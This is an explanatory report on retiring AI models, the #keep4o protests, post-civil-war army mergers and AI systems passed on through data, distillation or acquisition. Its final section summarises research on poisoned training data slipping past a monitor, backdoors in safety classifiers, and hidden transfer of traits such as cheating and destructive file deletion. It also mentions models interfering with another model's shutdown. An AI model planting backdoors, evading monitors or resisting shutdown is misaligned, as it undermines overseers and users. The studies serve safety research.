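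The protesters' best-known complaint was that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. The study ran each conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, producing 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures.

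| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice that they should have left to a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. This result concerned the researchers most.

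Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more than GPT-5-mini's. They did not test this explanation. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied even more, but it did not attract a similar following, which they think is because few people used it for conversation.

The study does not show that the users were wrong. It found no difference in empathy scores, but one may still exist, and users may have been missing a tone or sense of humour that the score did not measure. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, while OpenAI said that most people had moved to GPT-5.2. The first author's company built the scoring system, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. Still, the results on crises and advice suggest that a successor can be safer in one way and less safe in another, so an owner should check for this before the switch.

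### How a small group can hold up a retirement

People who lose something important have much more reason to act than people who gain a little. If a company retires an old model to improve its main product, most users may barely notice the benefit, while a few lose something they use every day. Those few will write to journalists, cancel subscriptions and encourage one another. The #keep4o posts had about 58 million views by the time Wu collected them.

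Whether people can leave also matters. Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving an organisation) and "voice" (staying and complaining). A person who wants a particular model cannot get it from a competitor, so complaining may be the only option.

Inside a company, a small group of users can have even more power to delay a shutdown. If the payroll team is the last to use an old agent and nobody has tested a replacement, the company cannot switch the agent off before payday. The owner should therefore ask what the remaining users do with the system as well as how many there are.

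GPT-4o is only partial evidence for this argument. Users who protested its retirement in August 2025 succeeded within a week of its being the default model, when it still had a very large number of users. Protesters failed in February 2026, when 0.1 percent of users chose it each day. The earlier protest had delayed the retirement by about six months.

### Attachment as a safety concern

Some people see the protests themselves as a reason for concern. Keeman and Keeman mention a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence users so much that they oppose its retirement. The model would not need any goal of its own. If a developer trains a model to produce answers that people like, some users will become attached to it and defend it. They would be protecting the model much as other models did in the experiments described in the previous section.

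OpenAI had some reason to worry about GPT-4o. In April 2025, it withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. That August, it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. In November, a member of its technical staff called GPT-4o an "insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. Wu counts this remark among the public statements that became part of the dispute.

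However, people defend many products that have not manipulated them, and attachment can have benefits. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some isolated or neurodivergent people could use a friendly chatbot to practise social skills. Many protesters resented the suggestion that they were addicted or deluded. An owner that dismisses every complaint as unhealthy attachment may miss real faults in the successor. It can instead check each specific claim, for example by asking people to compare both models' responses to the same writing task without knowing which model wrote which.

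### Rebuilding GPT-4o elsewhere

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that days before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users were trying to set up their own versions of it through the API and using the original model for training. This kind of distillation may copy GPT-4o's manner without matching its abilities.

After OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" on 17 February 2026, the API no longer offered the exact version of GPT-4o that people had used in ChatGPT. In August 2026, the newest fixed version available there dated from November 2024, according to Wu.

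Home-made copies of a retired model weaken one safety argument for retirement. If an owner withdraws a model because it handles crises badly, its most attached users may move to a copy with fewer protections. A copy might not have ChatGPT's system for sending sensitive conversations to a different model, for example. If the old model's manner is harmless, the owner could reduce demand for copies by offering that manner in the successor, as OpenAI tried to do with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. If the model is dangerous, the owner also needs to close the API and any other route to it.

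### A procedure for the handover

The three #keep4o studies examined how people reacted and how the models differed, but did not test ways of managing a retirement, so the evidence for the following steps is uneven.

1. Give notice. Platformer argues for at least several months, except where a model could cause catastrophic harm. Research on withdrawing ordinary software interfaces, which Wu reviews, also recommends early warnings and information about alternatives. But notice may not prevent protest. Posts under #keep4o reached their highest level around the February retirement, after two weeks' notice, and not in August, when there had been none.

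2. Run the old and new systems side by side, with a fixed end date. GPT-4o and its successors overlapped for about six months after the first protest. Few people were still choosing it by the end, although many would probably have switched anyway because GPT-5 was the default. OpenAI used a more orderly method when it began to retire Custom GPTs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, in October 2026 it stopped affected business customers from creating new ones but let them keep using existing ones until a set date. Once a customer has moved a Custom GPT to the new format, the original becomes read-only.

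3. Let users export their data. They need their conversations, files and standing instructions, and should save some examples of good answers to compare with the successor's. Lai recommends archives and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model, but did not test whether these help. The owner should remove other people's personal data from exports.

4. Support vulnerable users. Johnson expects some people to grieve as they would for a friend, so the notice should tell them where to find human help. The owner should also avoid jokes like the eulogy. Keeman and Keeman recommend testing a successor's psychological safety before the switch, and their results give some support for this. The case for the other measures rests on clinical opinion and common sense.

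5. Retrain the operators. As a former official warned when the Pentagon was removing Claude, staff who have learned one model's mistakes may overlook those of another. They should practise on cases where the successor is known to have gone wrong. This step follows from research on automation bias, and the GPT-4o studies do not address it.

6. Test every agent that calls the old system. This step has the firmest basis, because engineers can observe directly whether a call works.

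### Testing the agents that call the old system

Suppose a purchasing agent asks an older agent to check each invoice before it places the next order. For a trial period, engineers can send every request to both the old agent and its successor, let the purchasing agent act only on the old agent's answers, and compare the two sets. A difference may be an improvement, so a person who knows the work should review at least a sample of the differences.

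A trial with no failures still leaves some doubt. If n requests produce no failures, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about

3/n.

After 300 successful trial requests, the failure rate could still be close to 1 percent, so an agent that makes 10,000 requests a month could have nearly 100 failures in that time. This estimate assumes that the trial requests resemble later ones, so the trial should include unusual cases such as refunds and foreign currencies.

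Engineers should also check which name each agent uses to call the model. An agent that called "chatgpt-4o-latest" would have lost its model on 17 February 2026, while one that called the fixed version from November 2024 could have kept running. If a name always points to the newest version, the model behind it can also change without an error message. Engineers should use a fixed version during the trial and repeat the tests before moving to another.

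Once the successor passes its tests, engineers can let the purchasing agent act on the successor's answers for a small share of low-value orders, then gradually increase the share. They should block the route to the old system only after a full accounting cycle without serious errors. A person should approve the block, since some models have interfered with the shutdown of others.

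## Absorbing rival forces into one army

Some armed groups join the national army instead of disbanding. Their members draw a state salary and often keep the same weapons and officers. Good Authority's *Uniting warring armies after a civil war sounds like a good idea* (2016) cites a count by the political scientist Caroline Hartzell, in which nearly 40 percent of 128 civil war settlements between 1945 and 2006 included plans to combine the two sides' forces. A merger keeps fighters employed and under orders, but it also puts former enemies inside the army.

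### Four choices in a merger

A government can admit fighters individually or as whole units. Individual entry breaks up the old command structure, but it separates each fighter from the comrades who could protect him, so armed groups usually ask to join as units. Nepal insisted on individual entry and set standards for recruits. Only about 1,400 of more than 19,000 registered Maoist fighters joined the army, and most of the others took a cash payment.

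The next choice is whether to mix former enemies or keep them apart. The Democratic Republic of Congo tried two versions of mixing. Its first programme, *brassage*, put fighters from different groups into new brigades and posted them away from home. In 2007 the rebel general Laurent Nkunda won easier terms, known as *mixage*. His men joined brigades with government soldiers but stayed in their home province of North Kivu, where he still controlled them. The arrangement collapsed within the year.

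Assigning ranks also causes trouble. Rebel groups often promote people freely, and their best commanders may have no formal training. Career officers resent it if the army confirms the rebels' ranks, but if it retests them, the rebels may suspect their old enemies of rigging the test. When South Africa merged its apartheid-era army with liberation fighters after 1994, British advisers helped oversee how the new army assigned ranks.

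Finally, the two sides have to agree on how quickly to merge. Investigating officers and moving units takes longer than a few weeks, but a ten-year merger leaves the country with two armies for most of that time.

### Three answers to whether mergers keep the peace

In *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, Hoddie and Hartzell (2003) studied 16 peace agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power. Peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties had fully carried out the military terms. Hoddie and Hartzell argue that implementation is a costly signal, meaning an act whose sacrifices and risks an insincere party would not accept. A leader who admits former enemies to the army gives up some war aims and risks a revolt by his own followers.

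A later book by Hartzell and Hoddie covers all negotiated settlements of civil wars between 1945 and 1999. Peace was more likely to last when former rivals shared power in more areas, including politics, territory, the economy and the army. This supports broad settlements, but it is weaker evidence of what a merged army contributes by itself.

In *Rebel-Military Integration and Civil War Termination*, Glassmyer and Sambanis (2008) found that military integration had no significant effect on peace in either the short or the long term. They attribute this partly to agreements that were badly designed and never fully carried out, and so could not reassure anyone. They also think that integration works more by giving fighters an income than by making either side feel safe.

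These results can be reconciled. If full implementation helps but is rare, a study of all signed agreements, whether or not they were carried out, will find little effect on average. In that case, the practical response would be to write better agreements and fund them. Hoddie and Hartzell recommend that outside powers and donors support implementation.

In *United They Fall*, Krebs and Licklider (2016) reject that advice. They examined 11 mergers over four decades and judged the depth of each by whether most soldiers came from one side, whether individual units were mixed, and whether one side dominated the officer corps.

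| Integration | Outcome | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Serious violence resumed | Philippines, Rwanda, Sudan (after 1972), Zimbabwe |
| Mixed | Peace more or less held | Bosnia, Congo, Sierra Leone, South Africa |
| Deep | Peace fairly durable | Burundi, Lebanon, Mozambique |

Peace did last longer where armies were more deeply integrated. But Krebs and Licklider found no case in which they could persuasively credit the merger for the peace, or blame its failure for a new war. In their view, the same political conditions determine whether armies merge and whether peace lasts. Parties that distrust each other hold some forces back and may fight again. Bosnia's army, for example, still organises its units by nationality because the country is still divided.

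They also looked for the ways a merged army is supposed to help, and found that it usually did not send a costly signal, protect threatened communities, employ many potential spoilers or become a convincing symbol of the nation. Licklider points out elsewhere that in the states that built a common loyalty after a civil war, one side had usually won it.

The classification is debatable. Congo counts as a case of reasonably stable peace, although former rebels left its army in 2012 and captured a city of about a million people. Krebs and Licklider finished their research in early 2015, after the army had defeated these rebels and before their rebellion revived.

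### Why causation is hard to establish

Merging rival armies can appear to help keep the peace even when it has no effect. Suppose 100 countries settle civil wars. In 50 of them both sides want peace, and it lasts in 80 percent. In the other 50 at least one side does not want peace, and it lasts in 40 percent. Merging the armies changes neither rate, but 40 of the willing countries do it and only 10 of the unwilling ones. Peace therefore lasts in 72 percent of the countries that merge their armies and 48 percent of those that don't.

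Peace lasts in 36 of the 50 countries with merged armies (72 percent) and in 24 of the 50 without (48 percent). Merging therefore appears to add 24 percentage points, even though it had no effect. A researcher could correct for this by comparing willing countries only with other willing countries, but nobody can measure willingness directly, and leaders have reason to lie about it.

Timing creates another problem for studies of implementation. A merger takes years, so if war resumes after six months, a researcher will record the merger as incomplete even though the war interrupted it. This can make completed mergers look more useful than they are. Selection can have the opposite effect. Hartzell found that international mediation was the best single predictor of a merger, and if mediators tend to work on the worst wars, mergers will look less useful than they are. Statistics cannot separate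 these possibilities with only 16 agreements or 11 countries, so the findings depend heavily on how well the researchers know each case.

Sudan is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that mergers hardly matter. Its 1972 settlement, which split the southern command evenly, broke down in 1983 after President Gaafar Nimeiri tried to integrate the army more deeply and strengthen the central state. An attempt to complete integration against one side's wishes might start a war, even if incomplete integration rarely does.

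Krebs and Licklider have a similar worry about outsiders. Foreign governments and international bodies played a decisive role in five of the 11 mergers and a major role in three more, though outsiders who press for a merger do not have to live with the result. *Misplaced Faith in Military Integration after Civil War* (2016), a policy brief by Krebs and Licklider, argues that the money spent on mergers could do more good elsewhere, and that a strong army in an otherwise weak state may tempt generals to interfere in politics.

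A merger can also reward people for fighting. *Military Power-Sharing and Inclusion in Peace Processes* (Bell, Gluckstein and colleagues, 2018) reports that Sudan's 2005 peace agreement recognised two of more than twenty-four armed groups. Some of those left out then stepped up their attacks to win places in the army.

The objection, though, is mainly to outside pressure. In Sustainable Security's *The Missing Link(s) Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumption* (2017), Licklider accepts that outsiders can help when the local parties have themselves decided on a merger. He gives Burundi as an example of a war in which the future of the army was critical.

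### Congo: a rebel command inside the army

The National Congress for the Defence of the People (CNDP), led by Tutsi officers and supported by Rwanda, was the strongest rebel group in eastern Congo in 2008. In January 2009 Rwanda changed course and arrested the group's leader, Nkunda. His deputy, Bosco Ntaganda, agreed to join the Congolese army, although the International Criminal Court had already issued a warrant for his arrest for war crimes.

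Several thousand fighters joined the army within weeks. On 23 March the CNDP and the government signed an agreement that covered ranks, an amnesty and the group's future as a political party. But the former rebels refused postings outside the eastern provinces of North and South Kivu, and many continued to take orders from Ntaganda. UN investigators reported that his network made money from minerals and illegal taxes, and kept weapons that the army did not control.

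The government put up with this because it needed quiet in the east. After the elections of late 2011, it began to break up the network by reorganising units and trying to move officers away. In April 2012 President Joseph Kabila said he wanted Ntaganda arrested, and some former CNDP officers mutinied. They called themselves M23, after the agreement of 23 March 2009, which they accused the government of breaking. That November they captured Goma, the capital of North Kivu.

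Many former CNDP officers stayed in the army, so the merger won over part of the group. Those who left could leave quickly because they still had their units, their commanders and a source of money. The army and a UN force defeated M23 in 2013, but its leaders escaped abroad. M23 began fighting again in late 2021 with Rwandan support, and took Goma a second time in January 2025.

The government may not have had a better choice in 2009, because demanding that the fighters disperse would probably have ended the talks. Krebs and Licklider similarly argue that Congo's earlier national settlement required weak integration, because regional warlords opposed a strong central government that would interfere with their corrupt businesses.

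### Sudan: two years or ten

Sudan's government created the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in 2013, largely from militias that had terrorised the western region of Darfur. The RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, built up a force of perhaps 100,000 men and his own income from gold mining and from hiring out fighters for the war in Yemen. In 2021 he and the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seized power together.

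Under pressure from protesters and foreign governments, the two men signed an outline agreement in December 2022 to return to civilian rule. The RSF would join the regular army, on a timetable left to later talks. In those talks, the army wanted the merger finished in about two years, and the RSF wanted ten. They also disagreed about who would command the RSF in the meantime. Hemedti wanted to answer to a civilian head of state, not to Burhan.

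The parties missed two dates for signing a final agreement in early April 2023. On 15 April, fighting broke out in Khartoum. Each side blames the other for firing first. The war has since driven more than ten million people from their homes.

This dispute closely resembles the commitment problem that Walter describes. After a two-year merger, Hemedti would have had no troops to protect him, his business or his position. A ten-year merger would have left Burhan facing a rival army that might keep growing. A compromise of five or six years would have left both men partly exposed. Foreign mediators treated the number of years as negotiable, but neither general had reason to trust a promise about what would happen at the end.

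The timetable may still have been more a trigger than a cause. Both men wanted to rule, and both had been recruiting and moving troops for months. Without the talks, they might have fought later over something else.

### Wagner: absorbing a force after a mutiny

Wagner was a private Russian army under the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. It fought in Ukraine and several African countries, and recruited tens of thousands of convicts from Russian prisons. Most of its money came from the Russian state. President Vladimir Putin later said the government had spent about 86 billion roubles (around $1 billion) on it in one year. Prigozhin also had mining and security businesses in Africa.

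On 10 June 2023 the Russian defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin, who had for months accused the ministry's leaders of incompetence, refused. On 23 June he began a mutiny. His men took over a military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don, sent a column towards Moscow and shot down several Russian aircraft. He stopped the next day, after the president of Belarus negotiated a deal.

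Under the deal, the fighters could sign contracts with the ministry, go home or move to Belarus. The state dropped its charges against Prigozhin. In July the ministry said it had collected more than 2,000 pieces of equipment and about 20,000 small arms from Wagner. On 23 August Prigozhin and Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin, died when their plane crashed. Western officials suspected an assassination, which the Kremlin denied. Former Wagner fighters later joined the regular army, the national guard, Chechen units and the Africa Corps, a new force under the defence ministry.

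This worked as a way to end the threat to the government. Within about two months, Wagner lost its heavy weapons, its leaders and its independent command in Russia, and no second mutiny followed. Few governments could copy the method, because it depended on the state being much stronger than the force it was absorbing and on the force's commander turning back when he might have gone on.

Absorbing Wagner took longer in Africa, where governments had built their own security around its men. Wagner announced its departure from Mali only in June 2025, and many of its fighters there moved to the Africa Corps. In the Central African Republic it was still operating under its old name that summer. The way Prigozhin died may also make similar deals harder to reach, because any commander the Kremlin offers one now has a reason to doubt that he would survive it.

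### Burundi's mixed army

Burundi's merger went much further. Tutsi make up about 14 percent of the population but had long dominated the army, and Tutsi soldiers murdered the country's first elected Hutu president in 1993. The civil war that followed was partly about who controlled the army. The Arusha Agreement of 2000 barred any ethnic group from holding more than half of the army's places. From 2004 the army took in thousands of fighters from the main Hutu rebel group, gave rebel commanders a large share of senior posts, and put former enemies in the same units.

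In 2013 Samii, one of the researchers who studied Burundi's reintegration programme, asked how serving together had affected soldiers' attitudes. Samii used the army's compulsory retirement ages to compare soldiers just over the limit, who had to leave, with soldiers just under it, who stayed and served with former rebels. The two groups were probably much alike in other respects. Simply comparing people who stayed in the army with people who left would prove little, because the more tolerant might have chosen to stay.

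The soldiers who had served in the mixed army behaved with less prejudice towards the other ethnic group. Contrary to critics' fears, the quotas also did not seem to make ethnicity more important to them. This is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the cross-country studies provide, but it addresses a narrower question. It applies most directly to soldiers near retirement age, and soldiers who are less prejudiced may still follow their general into a coup.

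Burundi's army split in May 2015, but not along the old ethnic line. During mass protests against President Pierre Nkurunziza's decision to seek a third term, Godefroid Niyombare, a Hutu general and former rebel, announced that he had removed the president. One of his main partners was a Tutsi general from the old army. Loyal troops, who also came from both sides of the civil war, defeated the coup within two days.

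The merger suffered more in the aftermath. Gunmen killed several senior officers from both camps, and the government purged or drove out many soldiers from the old Tutsi-led army. Politicians could again sort soldiers into friends and enemies. Full civil war did not return, and the merged army may be part of the reason. Krebs and Licklider, writing before most of this had happened, thought that military stalemate and exhaustion explained more of Burundi's peace than the merger did.

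Pay may also have held the army together. Good Authority cites a study of why German soldiers kept fighting late in the Second World War, which found that meeting soldiers' basic needs does much to create loyalty. From 2007 Burundi sent thousands of troops to the African Union's mission in Somalia, where a soldier could earn many times his normal salary. Former rebels and former government soldiers could both get that money, but only through the army.

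### The Kurdish-led force in Syria

The most recent large merger is in Syria. The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led alliance of Kurds and Arabs, formed in 2015 with American encouragement to fight the Islamic State group. It had around 100,000 fighters at its peak, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and once held about a quarter of the country. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government in Damascus set out to regain control of the northeast.

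In March 2025 Syria's interim president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, and the commander of the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), Mazloum Abdi, agreed to integrate northeastern Syria's military and civilian institutions into the state, but did not settle how. The United States, which mediated, set an August deadline, then moved it to October and later to December, according to the Middle East Institute's *Integration or conflict in northeastern Syria*. The SDF said it needed time to work out details, while the government thought Abdi was stalling. As the last deadline approached, the two sides still disagreed about the form of the merger and the chain of command, according to the Syrian state news agency's chronology (Alalouni, 2026, *From agreement to dissolution*).

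In January 2026 government troops took the Kurdish districts of Aleppo and swept through the mostly Arab areas that the SDF had governed. Many of the SDF's Arab members defected. On 18 January the two sides signed an agreement under which SDF members would join the defence and interior ministries as individuals.

A second, softer agreement at the end of the month let the SDF keep some of its units, though it had lost most of its territory. The agreement provided for a new army division in the northeast that would include former SDF brigades, according to *Territorial control and main armed actors*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). The town of Kobani would have a separate brigade. Middle East Eye's *Syrian government and SDF agree ceasefire and integration deal* quotes a senior Kurdish official as saying that the brigades' commanders would also come from the region.

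The SDF also lost the protection of American forces, which finished leaving the Qasrak base on 16 April as part of a wider withdrawal described in Kurdistan24's *SDF Chief Sits Down with Al-Sharaa*. Walter's theory implies that this was a dangerous time for an outside power to leave, although fighters who join an army as brigades still have their weapons and comrades.

On 20 August Abdi declared the integration of military, security and administrative institutions "complete and finished", but gave no details of the new command arrangements (Hürriyet Daily News' *SDF integration into Syrian state complete*). Five days later he announced that the SDF had dissolved. According to Hijazi's *SDF Dissolution Strengthens Government Standing*, he became an adviser to the president, which gave him a position in the new order without troops of his own.

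*How far has the Kurdish-led group's integration into Syrian state gone?* (Sheikh Ali and Lin, 2026) quotes two researchers who disagreed about how much had changed. Suleiman Elias, who runs a research centre in the Kurdish city of Qamishli, was looking at what the leaders had agreed, and thought the two sides had largely settled the big issues, such as weapons, oil and border crossings. Arthur Quesnay of Paris 1 University said they were "really at the beginning", because the SDF still controlled the ground and the Kurdish administration still paid the salaries.

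According to Quesnay, the army had formed two brigades of about 1,300 former SDF fighters each and planned two more. Four such brigades would hold about 5,200 people, around 5 percent of the SDF at its peak, so they are only a small part of the merger. The 5 percent figure doesn't measure how many fighters remain outside the state, because many of the others had defected or moved to the interior ministry.

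Integrating the women's units, the YPJ, is one of the unfinished parts of the merger. Their commander said officials had rejected a proposal for them to join the army as a separate women's brigade or battalion (The Jerusalem Post's *After fighting ISIS, Kurdish women fighters search for a place*). In early September they were still negotiating to keep a combat role (Qereman, *Once symbols of war on Islamic State, Kurdish women fighters seek role*, 2026). By mid-November groups of them had returned from the interior ministry's academy, but the ministry had neither completed their integration nor paid them (ANHA's *Technical arrangements delay completion of integration process for YPJ*, 2026).

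By August, the transition had gone more smoothly than many people expected (Al Abdo, 2026, *Kurds weigh hope and caution as Syria's SDF dissolves*). An incident on 13 November gave some support to both optimists and sceptics. State security forces turned back a pro-government crowd heading to Qamishli, where it might have clashed with Kurds. But pro-SDF channels also shared a video of masked, armed Kurdish men without identifying patches driving through the city's Arab districts (McKeever, 2026, *This Week in Northern Syria*).

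The army the SDF is joining is itself a recent merger of rebel factions. New Lines Magazine's *Turkey’s Lingering Influence in Syria’s New Army* describes how command and local influence survived inside its divisions after they formally came under the defence ministry. McKeever told the magazine that the changes were at first "a rebranding", but that the army has since become much more of an institution. Former SDF brigades could follow the same path, or they could learn from the other factions to keep their own networks.

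### Warning signs

Four problems recur in these cases: a second chain of command, income the state does not control, unvetted leaders, and a deadline one side cannot accept.

| Force | Parallel command | Separate income | Unvetted leaders | Unacceptable deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNDP, Congo | Yes | Minerals and illegal taxes | Yes, one wanted for war crimes | No fixed date, but orders to leave the Kivus |
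| RSF, Sudan | Yes | Gold and foreign contracts | Yes | Two years, against the ten it wanted |
| Wagner, Russia | Yes | African businesses, besides state money | Yes | Contracts by 1 July 2023 |
| Former rebels, Burundi | Informal networks | None comparable | Largely | No |
| SDF, Syria | Unclear | Kurdish administration still paying salaries in August 2026 | Little public information | End of 2025, before the January fighting |

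The signs reinforce one another. Ntaganda could refuse a posting because his men obeyed him, and they had reason to obey partly because he could reward them. A deadline, such as the three weeks the Russian defence ministry gave Prigozhin, is most dangerous when the other signs are already present, because the commander then stands to lose everything at once.

Three of the five cases were included because they went wrong, so the table cannot show how often a merger with all four signs succeeds. Burundi also took in leaders without much vetting, yet its army stayed together for a decade. It had no rebel force with its own region and money.

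Of the four, pay is probably the easiest for a government to change. In Congo, commanders used to hand out their soldiers' wages, which let them steal some of the money and claim more for men who did not exist. From 2006, a European Union mission helped the army count its soldiers and pay them through a channel separate from their commanders. This reduced the theft but did little to weaken Ntaganda's control over his men, because his money came from mines and roadblocks rather than the payroll.

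## Folding an AI system into a successor or another organisation's stack

A government that merges two armies has to take in whole people, with their habits and friendships, but the new owner of an AI system can choose how much of it to keep. From least to most, the owner can keep only the old system's data, train a successor on its outputs (distillation), combine its weights with another model's (weight merging), or run the whole system alongside their own. Each option can carry over the old system's faults, even through material that looks harmless.

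### Keeping only the data

Suppose an insurer buys a smaller rival, switches off the rival's AI claims agent and keeps only the agent's case notes and past decisions. If the insurer's own system looks up these records as it works, a wrong record affects one case, and staff can correct it. If the insurer instead trains its system on the records, their influence spreads through the weights, and it is hard to remove the effect of a single record.

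AI developers screen training data for harmful content, but Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that harmful data can pass this screening. They asked Claude for training examples that would make a small experimental model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses, which Claude could practise against. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

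Few sellers have a reason to poison their own records, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often inherited data is harmful. But passing a screen is little assurance that data is safe if the supplier could have practised against that screen. A buyer should keep the details of its screen private and test the trained model as well as the data.

Reading a sample of the records may not help much either. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors, which are hidden triggers, such as particular words, that switch on behaviour a model does not otherwise show. A small, constant number of bad examples was enough to plant one in a safety classifier, however large the training set was. If that number is 250 and a reviewer reads 1,000 records at random from a set of 10,000, the reviewer will almost certainly see some of the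 bad ones. In a set of a million, the chance of missing them all is about 0.999^250, or 78 percent.

Diluting the inherited data with the buyer's own clean data as a precaution can make unwanted behaviour more common. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small model on 600 exchanges in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received one that has fallen out of use since the nineteenth century. When "Michael" then asked about other subjects, the model answered like someone from that century 8 percent of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 similar exchanges in which other users received bird names still in use, the figure rose to 72 percent for Michael and stayed low for everyone else.

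The same pattern appeared with a harmful trait. A model trained on examples of cheating together with a particular instruction gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time under that instruction. When clean examples made up most of the training set, the rate rose to 16 percent, while answers under an ordinary instruction barely changed.

The researchers suggest that if every odd example involves both Michael and birds, the model can learn to link the odd style to either. By their explanation, clean examples about birds rule out the birds, so the model links the style to Michael.

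A takeover could create this situation by accident. The rival's records may all carry its name or form template, while the insurer's otherwise similar records do not. A model trained on both could learn a bad habit from the rival's records and show it only when the rival's former customers make a claim, because their records carry that label. Tests on either set of data alone would miss this, so the insurer needs to test a model trained on the final mixture.

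Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such labels before mixing data. In one experiment, the effect disappeared in all nine settings when they removed the names, but they knew what the trigger was and have not tested the method on data with an unknown trigger. Their language experiments also used two small models and purpose-built data.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

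In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate the answers of an old one (the teacher). The student gains some of the teacher's skills and style, but not its memory or credentials. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., July 2025) showed that the student can also gain traits that are not visible in the answers.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls, then asked it only to continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers. A student model trained on these lists became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

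van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with other models and preferences. In one extreme case, a student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary model. Inspecting the numbers would have revealed little. When the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish one teacher's lists from ordinary ones, it did barely better than guessing. The effect was uneven, though. One of the three models they tested hardly changed, and some students became less likely to name the animal that their teacher loved.

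The original explanation depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, meaning they started from the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher, even on an unrelated task, then tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, which can change its behaviour on other tasks. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

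Later experiments show that more than simple preferences can pass this way. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, triggers and cheating. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested agents that could delete files and accounts.

| What the teacher did | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in French if the prompt contained a female name | 23.5% of prompts with female names | 0% of prompts with male names |
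| Cheated at chess | 58.3% of games | 10.9% for the untrained model |
| Counted letters accurately | 59.8% correct | 27.3% for the untrained model |
| Preferred destructive actions | Destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes | 6.4% for the untrained model |

The last row matters most to someone replacing an agent. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete things when a milder action, such as archiving a file, would do. They then collected its records from harmless tasks and removed every record that mentioned deletion or anything like it. A student trained on the remaining records still tended to delete things. A control student, whose teacher had learned from the same tasks but with reversible actions, destroyed something in 11.2 percent of episodes, so the style of the records explains only a small part of the difference.

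An AI auditor removed only one of 1,200 records, and transfer did not fall. The researchers suspect that the filter itself may have created a signal through the tasks it left in, because it discarded between 39 and 84 percent of the biased teacher's records but almost none of the control teachers'. They could not confirm this.

These results varied greatly between training runs. Three otherwise identical students chose a destructive action first in 9, 38 and 60 percent of ambiguous tasks. They usually obeyed when the instructions explicitly prohibited destruction, which suggests that a new owner should write such prohibitions down rather than rely on a model's judgement.

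The two studies got different results on whether students pick up a teacher's triggered behaviour. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only after a certain phrase, its students did not pick up the behaviour. The French experiment used far more training data, and the destructive teacher may have learned its rule too weakly to pass it on.

### Whether a different base model prevents transfer

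If hidden traits passed only between models with the same base, a developer could avoid them by choosing a student model with a different base. Some evidence supports this limit. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank and colleagues (2026) tried to pass three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in both directions and found no transfer.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer of a teacher model's animal preference to a student in every combination they tested, including models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Transfer was usually much weaker when the two models did not share a base. Among runs in which the student's preference rose above that of every control student, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points when teacher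 and student shared a base. It typically rose by less than 1 point when the models had the same design but different starting weights and training data order, although it rose by 61 points in one such run.

Using a different base model therefore lowers the risk but does not remove it. Most of these experiments used very small models, and they covered only preferences for animals, trees and colours. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which finds that related traits tend to transfer together, also leaves tests on leading commercial models to future work.

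Others doubt that the effect is reliable enough to matter much. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a low-compute form of training that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the originals unchanged. But Tang and colleagues observed it when training all of a model's weights.

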